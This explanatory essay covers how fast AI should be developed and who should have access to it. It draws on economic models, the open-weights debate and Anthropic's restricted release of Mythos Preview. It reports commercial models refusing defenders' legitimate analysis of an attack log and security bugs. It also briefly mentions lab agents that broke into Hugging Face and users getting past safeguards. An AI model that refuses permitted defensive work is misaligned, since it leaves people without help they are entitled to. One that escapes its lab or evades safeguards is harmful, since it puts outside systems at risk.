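In the model, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the ratio of annual growth to the annual risk of extinction. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption. This value rises as people get richer, since they have more to live for and less need of further income. How fast it rises depends on γ (gamma), which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, doubling a rich person's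 income adds as much satisfaction as doubling a poor person's. People should then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start in either case.

In a second model, the risk is a single gamble at the start. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting when AI raises growth from 2% to 10%.

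| Value of γ | AI does not affect death rates | AI halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives raise the limit far more than greater wealth does. For γ = 2, even infinite consumption raises it only from 4.9% to 7.1%, whereas increasing life expectancy from 100 to 200 years raises it to 29%.

These limits apply to a choice between using AI and never using it. A one-year delay gives up much less growth. Applying Jones's second model to a year of 2% growth followed by 10% growth gives a threshold of about 0.2 percentage points when γ is 2, and 0.7 when γ is 1. If AI would also prevent half of all deaths, the threshold for γ = 2 rises to a little under 0.6 points.

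Jones does not model how safety research during a delay could reduce the risk. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses, and later found a coding error that had hidden some cases in which a pause was the best choice. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would make them more cautious.

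Spending more on safety may be an alternative to delay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Delay is wasteful if spending can achieve the same safety without slowing development, but money cannot fully replace time if researchers first need to see how each new model behaves.

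### Bostrom on timing

Bostrom's views on delay depend heavily on whose lives he counts. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he counted the vast number of people who could live if humanity spread through space. Each year of delay would prevent many of those lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a tiny share of them, while extinction would lose them all. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

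His 2026 paper counts only people who are already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live around 1,400 more years. An immediate launch would therefore increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

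Like Jones's limits, these figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom also asks how long people should wait if safety research steadily reduces the danger. Let p be the chance of catastrophe today and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

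t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is over nine years. If a 20% risk falls by only a hundredth each year, people should launch at once, because waiting achieves too little.

These results rely on a simplification that overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. The actual rate is now about 0.73%, because most people are not yet old. Putting the actual rate into the formula lengthens the eight-month delay to more than a decade. As he argues, waiting still does harm and eventually stops being worthwhile, but the case for only a brief pause becomes much weaker.

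Old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, and Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the best delay. Some people would weigh their grandchildren's prospects against their own. In an introduction to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that the paper leaves out other important factors, including the long-term future. The mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads it as an argument for accelerationism. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. His criticism fits the paper's passages favouring faster progress towards superintelligence better than those recommending a pause before its release.

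### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Delay can also help people find out how dangerous a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can adopt a productive new technology that may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some industries that adopted it cannot switch back to the old one. In this model, the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up as time passes without a disaster.

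In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without one, the estimated chance falls to about 8%. Half of the industries using the technology could not abandon it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises output growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points. The technology that raises growth more deserves more caution because it would also do more damage, and because its large long-run benefits make a short wait less important.

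Acemoglu and Lensman study how fast industries adopt a technology, not how fast developers improve it, so their results support gradual adoption more directly than slower development. They also assume that people learn about dangers at the same rate however many industries use the technology. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that if people learn about harms mainly through use, society should generally adopt AI faster so that problems come to light sooner. Learning through use is sensible for harms that people can notice and correct, such as bad medical advice, but not for a catastrophe that nobody survives.

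Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a regulator oversees a company that may know more than the regulator, gain more from success and care less about harm. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company can scale up the technology in each period. The regulator raises the cap as evidence arrives, and the company may go more slowly than the cap allows.

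The cap is also the only rule offering this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later, so it does not depend on a promise that politicians might break. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap, two of the hardest parts of pacing AI in practice.

### If AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the urgency on both sides. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Factory owners took around 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and businesses to adopt AI at a similarly gradual pace, however quickly the models improve. They would rather make society more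 resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict development in anticipation of superintelligence.

If AI adoption is slow, slowing frontier development would delay few benefits for some time, because most organisations have yet to make good use of existing models. It would also achieve little, because institutions would already have years to adapt. The small loss might still be worth accepting as a precaution in case adoption is faster than expected.

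Their view is mainly about how AI spreads through the economy, so rapid progress on tests and in mathematics does not refute it. The Hugging Face attack is harder to reconcile with it, because the agents involved were inside a laboratory, needed no customers, and reached another company's systems within days. Automated AI research does not need customers either, since a developer can give a new model work on its successor as soon as training ends. Some of the dangers from laboratories may therefore come sooner than the benefits of AI, which depend on how quickly hospitals and regulators act.

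## What is the case for broad public access to advanced AI?

Most users of advanced AI reach it through a company's app or website, with the model running on the company's computers. If a model has open weights, people can run their own copy. Supporters of broad access often defend both kinds of access, but a company or government can withdraw only the company's service.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, limit requests, cut off a user, update the safeguards or shut the model down. The developer can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded.

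The same powers make users of a service dependent on the developer and its government. In July 2026, two people told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the early users themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases.

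| | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can cut off a user? | The developer, sometimes under government pressure | Nobody |
| Who can monitor use? | The developer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Can users keep their data on their own computers? | Usually not | Yes |
| Can users retrain the model? | Only as the developer allows | Yes |
| Can users delay the next model? | No | No |

Developers have also tried sharing model weights with only a limited group. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to academics and others case by case, but someone leaked them within about a week (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023).

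### Spreading power

OpenAI's main argument for broad access is that power should be spread widely. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that either a few companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and he thinks the second is much better. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set the goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

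The case for broad access assumes that a small group with exclusive use of very capable AI could gain power over everyone else, and that wide access would prevent this. Nobody has yet seized power with AI, so the first assumption rests on reasoning about how it could happen. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, whereas a small group could use AI systems to do much of their work. It describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, has unrestricted use of the company's next model and gradually uses it for personal ends. The mechanism is plausible because soldiers and officials who refuse to take part are an important check on coups, and AI systems that could do their work would weaken that check.

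The second assumption is weaker, because the executive has a model the public lacks. Suppose a company's staff always get a new model six months before everyone else. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the staff's model can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as the public's can. If each doubling took twice as long, the ratio would be about 1.8. Slower development would narrow the gap between insiders and the public, as long as companies did not hold models back for longer.

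Power also depends on chips, because someone who downloads a model and runs one copy has far less power than a company that can run a million. The United States has about 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing capacity and China about 15%, according to Fortune (2026). *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a developer that publishes weights but keeps its data and computing power to itself has not shared the capacity to produce or contest the model.

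In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that access to finished models is not enough. He proposes a research commons with enough computing power for universities and others to work at the frontier. This would spread the ability to build advanced AI as well as use it, but somebody would have to pay for the computing power and decide who gets it.

Broad access can keep a few companies from monopolising the uses of AI, and open weights protect people from losing a tool they depend on. Neither does much about a group with a secret model, because outsiders would need to know the model exists before they could respond.

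### Learning from use

OpenAI releases a series of increasingly capable models so that the company and society can learn from each one before the next arrives, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2, but it held back the full version for about nine months because it feared misuse. Altman now calls that fear "a misplaced worry", but credits the episode with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

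OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the case for broad public access depends on how AI progresses. The company used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. People could then learn little from earlier systems, and could prepare only by treating them with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so it believes the best way to make the next one safe is to study the current one in use.

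Wide use reveals things that a laboratory would struggle to find out. For example, Anthropic learned from the many users of its coding agent that people approve the great majority of the agent's permission requests. Seger and colleagues add that a developer can release larger versions in stages and review the evidence after each stage, which also gives institutions time to strengthen vulnerable systems.

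But what people learn from one model may not apply to the next. OpenAI itself calls such lessons "useful but not definitive", and they will become less useful if automated research makes each model much more capable than the last. Public use also cannot expose faults in a model that only the developer's staff can run, such as the OpenAI prototype involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that withholding models from the public probably reduces misuse in the near term, because defenders can keep a lead over attackers, but is likely to be harmful in the longer term, because a sudden jump in the capabilities of public models could catch society unprepared. The medium-term effect is unclear.

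Iterative deployment is therefore also an argument for a manageable pace. Altman writes that society and technology "co-evolve, and that requires time". If a company releases every model promptly but only weeks apart, people get access but little chance to adapt. OpenAI also says it might limit access to trusted users, or release something a model had developed instead of the model itself, if the risks became unacceptable.

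### Tools for defenders

After the July 2026 attack, news spread that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese open-weight model because American models refused to help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) largely confirms this. Its staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, but it contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers. With AI they finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and no stolen credentials left the company.

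*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a later account that identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused "a large part" of the work, so they may have done some of it. Hugging Face's own disclosure describes using GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack, which is different from using it to fight off the intruders.

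Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission", though he has an interest in the argument because his company distributes open models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, made a similar point about Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He wrote that it had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to handle, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

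Hugging Face drew a more modest conclusion in its disclosure, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack and saying the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed-model companies could also meet much of the need by approving security teams in advance, though a team would have to trust that the approval would still work in an emergency. A ban on open weights would not have prevented this attack, because the agents were running on OpenAI's own closed models.

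The broader argument assumes that defenders benefit at least as much as attackers when both have the same tools. That assumption is plausible for software, where a developer can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every customer. Amodei doubts that it holds everywhere. In a post for Anthropic, he argues that AI might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wants tests before release to settle such questions.

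### Inspection by outsiders

Unlike most users of a hosted service, someone who has a model's weights can record the network's internal activity, retrain it, or repeat an experiment on a version that the developer cannot change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that open weights allow more people to evaluate a model and look for vulnerabilities. Open weights also make research less dependent on a company's goodwill, which matters when the results might embarrass the company.

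Open-weight models are harder to inspect than open-source software, whose code anyone can read and correct, though supporters often compare the two. A programmer can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular line, but nobody can read a model's billions of numerical weights in the same way. Published weights also do not reveal the training data. When researchers find a fault, the developer can publish a better version but cannot make everyone stop using the old one.

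Models can sometimes be inspected closely without being published. Seger and colleagues describe a range of options between full release and secrecy, including access for selected researchers. An evaluator embedded in a company could examine a model that the public has never seen, whereas an open release allows inspection only once the model is finished. But the company can control what the evaluator publishes, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence. Open models are therefore most useful for developing inspection methods in public, while evaluators inside the companies are better placed to examine the models that determine the pace of AI development.

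### Income, health and learning

Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s. They note that average lifespans had risen by about 23 years by the end of the century, partly because electricity helped improve medicine and sanitation. The analogy makes large benefits from AI conceivable, but it cannot establish their size or timing.

Experiments offer more direct evidence, although the best-known ones tested models that are now old. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support workers. Those with an AI assistant solved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained the most. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, found that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without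 one.

Access can also do harm. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary one did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm, so the design of a tool can matter as much as whether people have it.

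Cost and language also limit who benefits. Companies commonly charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and the same text often takes more tokens in other languages than in English. A service that charges the same price per token worldwide can therefore cost more for people who do not write in English. If a model's weights are open, communities that the largest companies neglect can adapt it to their own language.

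The experiments support wider use of AI, but none required a newer model than people already had. People can also sometimes benefit from an AI tool without using it themselves. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug discovery system, which only a small number of researchers would need to use for patients everywhere to benefit from the medicines.

### The open-weights letter

Companies made most of these arguments together on July 24, 2026, in the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The launch of Kimi K3 a week earlier had alarmed American companies because the model came close to the best closed models at a much lower price. The White House accused its developer, Moonshot, of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5, a practice called distillation. Moonshot denied this. US officials threatened sanctions, and the letter's signers wanted to prevent wider restrictions.

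The original text of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without the cost of training one, increase competition, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. It also warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that a small number of them would be "single points of failure". The signers concede that developers lose control of weights once they are published, but they oppose a ban. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a common technique and want narrow rules against its unlawful use.

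The letter had 25 signers at its launch. PPC Land counted 77 a few days later, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reports more than 270 by August 3. This shows broad support among businesses, but many of them stand to profit. Shepard's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) notes that wider use of open models could raise Nvidia's chip sales. Meta and Mistral have built open models, Hugging Face distributes them, and Microsoft rents out the computers that run them. Many of the startups that signed would benefit from cheaper AI.

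OpenAI and Google, which earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, did not sign the letter at first. Both signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Before OpenAI signed, Altman had said he was "glad to see" the support for open models, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reported. Signing was consistent with OpenAI's earlier statements, which had described American models as a form of "soft power". It also required little change, because OpenAI already published some open-weight models and the letter does not require any signer to publish its best model.

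Anthropic still did not sign. Amodei agreed that open weights broaden access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. He rejected the claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. Sacks accused the leading closed-model companies of wanting the government to eliminate their competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was his aim. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) calls the whole debate "extremely opportunistic". Each side has money at stake, so their motives are a poor guide to which is right.

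The U.S. government has not imposed the ban that the signers feared. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist by mid-October. The letter is more about who can use and adapt AI than about how fast the frontier advances. But its call for a "plural" frontier could affect the pace, because each additional frontier developer would also have to agree to any slowdown.

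### Why using AI is different from deciding its pace

According to Seger and colleagues, "democratising AI" can mean four things: letting more people use it, letting more people help develop it, sharing the profits, or giving the public influence over decisions about it. Public influence is different from broad access, since the public might choose to restrict access. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) similarly distinguishes making AI accessible from putting its development under collective control.

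A ChatGPT subscriber can choose what to ask and whether to cancel, but cannot inspect OpenAI's training plans or vote on them. Altman and Pachocki expect AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. The company chose that goal, and a billion more users would not gain any right to change it. Their subscriptions might even help OpenAI reach it sooner by helping to pay for chips and researchers. Customers could in principle pressure a company by leaving together, but they would need to organise, and a company with patient investors could keep training without them.

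Helping to build a model gives people more influence, but only over that model. More than 1,000 volunteers developed BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Hugging Face coordinated the project, and the French government funded it. The volunteers helped decide what BLOOM would be but had no influence over how fast other developers moved.

In OpenAI's principles, Altman writes that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and should not be "just made by AI labs". In a separate document, he and Pachocki call for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary. Neither document gives the public a vote or veto over OpenAI's own schedule, and the universal access they promise would not provide one.

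Access does give people knowledge. A legislator who has watched an AI agent complete a difficult task can better judge both companies' predictions and critics' warnings. Independent researchers can test public models and publish results that the developers did not choose. Access therefore helps with two of the conditions for real authority, information and understanding. This is also a reason to worry about companies keeping their best models for internal use, since voters and most officials would then have to rely on descriptions from people with something to gain.

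Even broad access gives people incomplete knowledge of what AI can do. Most people see how a model handles their own tasks, which may reveal little about its ability to conduct AI research or attack a computer network. They also see only released models, so their impression of the most advanced AI may be months out of date. To use what they know to influence the pace of development, they need an institution that can examine unreleased models and has the power to delay the next one.

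## What is the case for restricting access, and can access stay broad while development slows?

A model that helps millions of people write software may also help a few of them break into a hospital's computers. People who favour restricting access argue that some abilities are too dangerous to make widely available, even if most users would put them to good use. A developer can keep a model's weights private, block certain requests, serve only vetted customers, or keep the model inside the company.

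### When one user could do great harm

Bostrom gave this argument a general form in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually develop capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at preventing individuals and governments from misusing them.

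His main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If physics had allowed people to build a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, millions would have been able to build one, and some of them would have done so.

When a single user could cause a catastrophe, the number of users matters a great deal. Suppose one person in a million would use a tool that way. If 1,000 people have the tool, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 0.1%. If a million people have it, the chance is about 63%, and with ten million it is nearly certain.

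This reasoning applies only if one user can cause a catastrophe and others have no practical way to defend against it. Bostrom does not claim to know that a technology this dangerous is possible. His possible remedies include surveillance of everyone on Earth, which he accepts could help a tyrant, so even someone who believes his hypothesis may fear the surveillance more than the technology.

Biology is the most commonly cited candidate. Amodei fears that AI could help turn a virus into a weapon faster than anyone could defend against it. His fear draws on the Covid-19 pandemic, when even the US government's crash vaccine programme was a huge operation. The evidence on what models add is mixed. In 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners found that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in the experts' own specialities. But in a trial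 that summer, the research group Active Site asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory steps like those needed to build a virus, and 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core steps, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Beginners evidently needed more than knowledge of what to do. Both studies tested models that are now more than a year old.

Software is easier to defend, because one fix can protect every user, but the fix may come too late. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect a period in which AI can attack critical systems before anyone has used AI to secure them. A temporary restriction makes most sense in that situation, because it can end once those systems are secured.

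### Anthropic's position on open weights

Nobody can recall published weights, so a mistaken release is permanent. Amodei makes this point in Anthropic's July 2026 statement of its position on open weights, but he ranks it second among his worries. His first is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. It would not matter whether such a model had open weights. He thinks the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to an army and a security service.

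He therefore sees little use in barring American companies from Chinese open models, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He would require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo safety tests before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes a tiered system in which developers may publish more capable models once they have shown that doing so is safe.

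Testing avoids a blanket rule, but it has to catch more risks in an open model than in a closed one, because users can retrain an open model after the test. Testing also has to be worldwide. Amodei concedes that the Chinese government would have to take part, and thinks it might, because biological weapons threaten China too.

Opponents of restriction reply that attackers already have cheap open models. This objection is strong unless the restricted model can do something the open ones cannot, so the case for restriction depends on how far open models lag behind. Kimi K3's arrival suggested that the lag had become short, although a model can score close to the leading models on general tests and still be worse at carrying out attacks.

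Keeping models closed is also an imperfect barrier to misuse. Scher and colleagues note that users can fairly easily craft requests that get past developers' safeguards. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that the Hugging Face attack is evidence against walled gardens. The attack is evidence against trusting a developer to contain its own models, but it is much weaker evidence about misuse by outsiders, because no outsider started it.

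### Distillation

Rivals can also learn from a model whose weights stay private. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs only accounts with the service, and the method takes much less computing power than learning to produce such answers from scratch.

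Amodei writes that distillation cannot enable China to match American abilities, but can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier and partly make up for a shortage of chips. He wants the government to stop industrial-scale distillation and tighten chip export controls. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped development, because it would have no newer models to distil and fewer American ideas to copy.

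If that is right, any widely available service helps rivals keep up, and a developer could protect its lead by releasing models later or to fewer people. That would also restrict ordinary customers, almost none of whom are distilling anything. Amodei's narrower proposal is to target the large distillation operations, which would affect customers less but depends on distinguishing a distiller's thousands of accounts from those of ordinary customers.

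Mishcon de Reya finds the complaint about distillation odd from an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books, but that inconsistency does not make distillation less effective. Its second objection is stronger. It says Anthropic's argument is really about which state holds powerful AI rather than about safety, because Anthropic sells to the US government and military. Someone who trusts neither government gains little from the American lead in itself, though they might still value it if it gave American companies room to slow down.

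### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest trial of restricted access began on April 7, 2026. Anthropic had trained a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to 11 other large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes flaws the model found early on, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

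The model found flaws much faster than people could fix them. After about six weeks, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in the partners' software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions before with an earlier Claude model. Maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, had fixed a smaller share, 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

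In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the public record for the security company VulnCheck nearly five months after the launch.

| Findings in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's models | 26,153 |
| Entered in Anthropic's public ledger | 2,736 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed, according to the ledger | 202 |

Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Eighteen flaws already had fixes when Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it competes for attention with projects like this one, but Garrity also calls AI tools incredibly valuable for finding flaws.

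These numbers understate the benefit because they mostly leave out the partners' repairs to their own products. They also show that the delay is in getting flaws fixed. In the three weeks after Anthropic began offering a security tool to business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker but generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic's explanation is that companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. So for much of the world's software, giving a decent model to everyone who can apply a fix may help more than giving the best model to a few who can only report the problem.

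The head start was short as well. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported on May 7, a month after the launch, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. By comparison, the software industry normally gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. OpenAI had its own safeguards, though, so attackers did not automatically gain the capabilities defenders had a month earlier. Nobody can count how many attacks the restrictions prevented.

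### Who chooses the defenders?

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme checks who users are and what they do. OpenAI blocks fewer requests from approved defenders but still refuses those that could cause real harm. The top tier, for people who protect critical infrastructure, includes GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer guardrails. Such a scheme could spare defenders the refusals Hugging Face received.

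Restricting access also gives two companies the power to decide who gets the best protection. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A small company is less likely than a bank to succeed at that, and an attacker will usually prefer the target without the best tools. Restriction can therefore strengthen large companies even if nobody intends it to. Critics quoted by The Next Web think Anthropic does intend it, and that its reluctance about open weights protects its business.

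Anthropic has widened access in steps. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that about 200 organisations had access by June, with the new ones spread over 15 countries. In August the company set aside $35 million in credits to help open-source maintainers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Since October 6, qualifying security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access. Each step makes the scheme fairer but gives attackers more accounts to steal or obtain by deception. That added risk is reasonable if defenders have used the earlier months well, but for open-source software their record so far is poor.

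Restriction also makes a company's claims hard to check. The security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* he objects that Anthropic withholds the details and "just says 'trust us'". The UK's AI Security Institute did test the model and found that it was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, so the claims do not rest on Anthropic's word alone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the restriction at its launch in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

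A company can withhold a model without keeping its abilities secret. Anthropic published a long technical description of Mythos Preview on the day it declined to release the model. The public is much worse off when a developer does not disclose that a model exists.

### Pace and access are separate choices

Withholding Mythos Preview from the public did not slow Anthropic's research. The company was testing the model on its own research tasks that month.

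Some policies, however, affect pace and access together. felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, points out that a moratorium on data centres would limit everyday use as much as research, while a flat tax on AI output would burden ordinary users and do little to reduce the risks from more capable models. The essay recommends capping the computing power companies use for research to slow frontier development, and separately taxing the use of the most capable models to slow job losses.

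Fast or slow development can each be combined with broad or narrow access. Accelerationists want fast development and broad access. The signers of the open-weights letter, which Microsoft published, also want broad access and do not ask for slower development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "Situational Awareness" (2024) that the United States should race ahead under tight security and keep its methods from China. He hoped a large lead would leave time for safety work near the end. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed slower development with narrow access, where one secure international laboratory would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project would slow frontier development while people keep using existing models.

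| Combination | Defended by | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and broad | Accelerationists, many supporters of open weights | Many outsiders can examine released models but have little time with each |
| Fast and narrow | Aschenbrenner | A small group has to judge the newest systems at full speed, mostly unseen |
| Slow and broad | Scher and colleagues, AI Futures Project | Outsiders have both time and models to study, but inspectors must watch chips and research |
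| Slow and narrow | Hausenloy and colleagues | Experts have time, and everyone else depends on what they disclose |

Few people's views fit one row exactly. Amodei wants to slow development, sell most models widely and restrict access to the most dangerous abilities. Fast development with narrow access looks worst for oversight because it allows the least time and the fewest observers. Its defenders accept this because they think losing the race would be worse.

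### How "slow and broad" would work

Scher and colleagues propose the strictest version, an agreement that would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They think it might have to last for decades. Inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and smaller ones would need no permission. Developers could not use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Many models available in 2025 had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, so the best legal models would be the old ones. Companies could keep running those for customers, in data centres open to inspection. The authority in charge could exempt safe projects such as self-driving cars and medical tools.

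People would keep the versions of services like ChatGPT that existed when the agreement began, but they would give up whatever better general models could have done for them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this drawback.

The AI Futures Project offers American regulators a milder version in which development continues. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. In the group's wider international plan, companies in several countries would advance slowly and disclose "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's idea of broad access is therefore mainly hosted services and open research, which supporters of open weights would consider a poor substitute.

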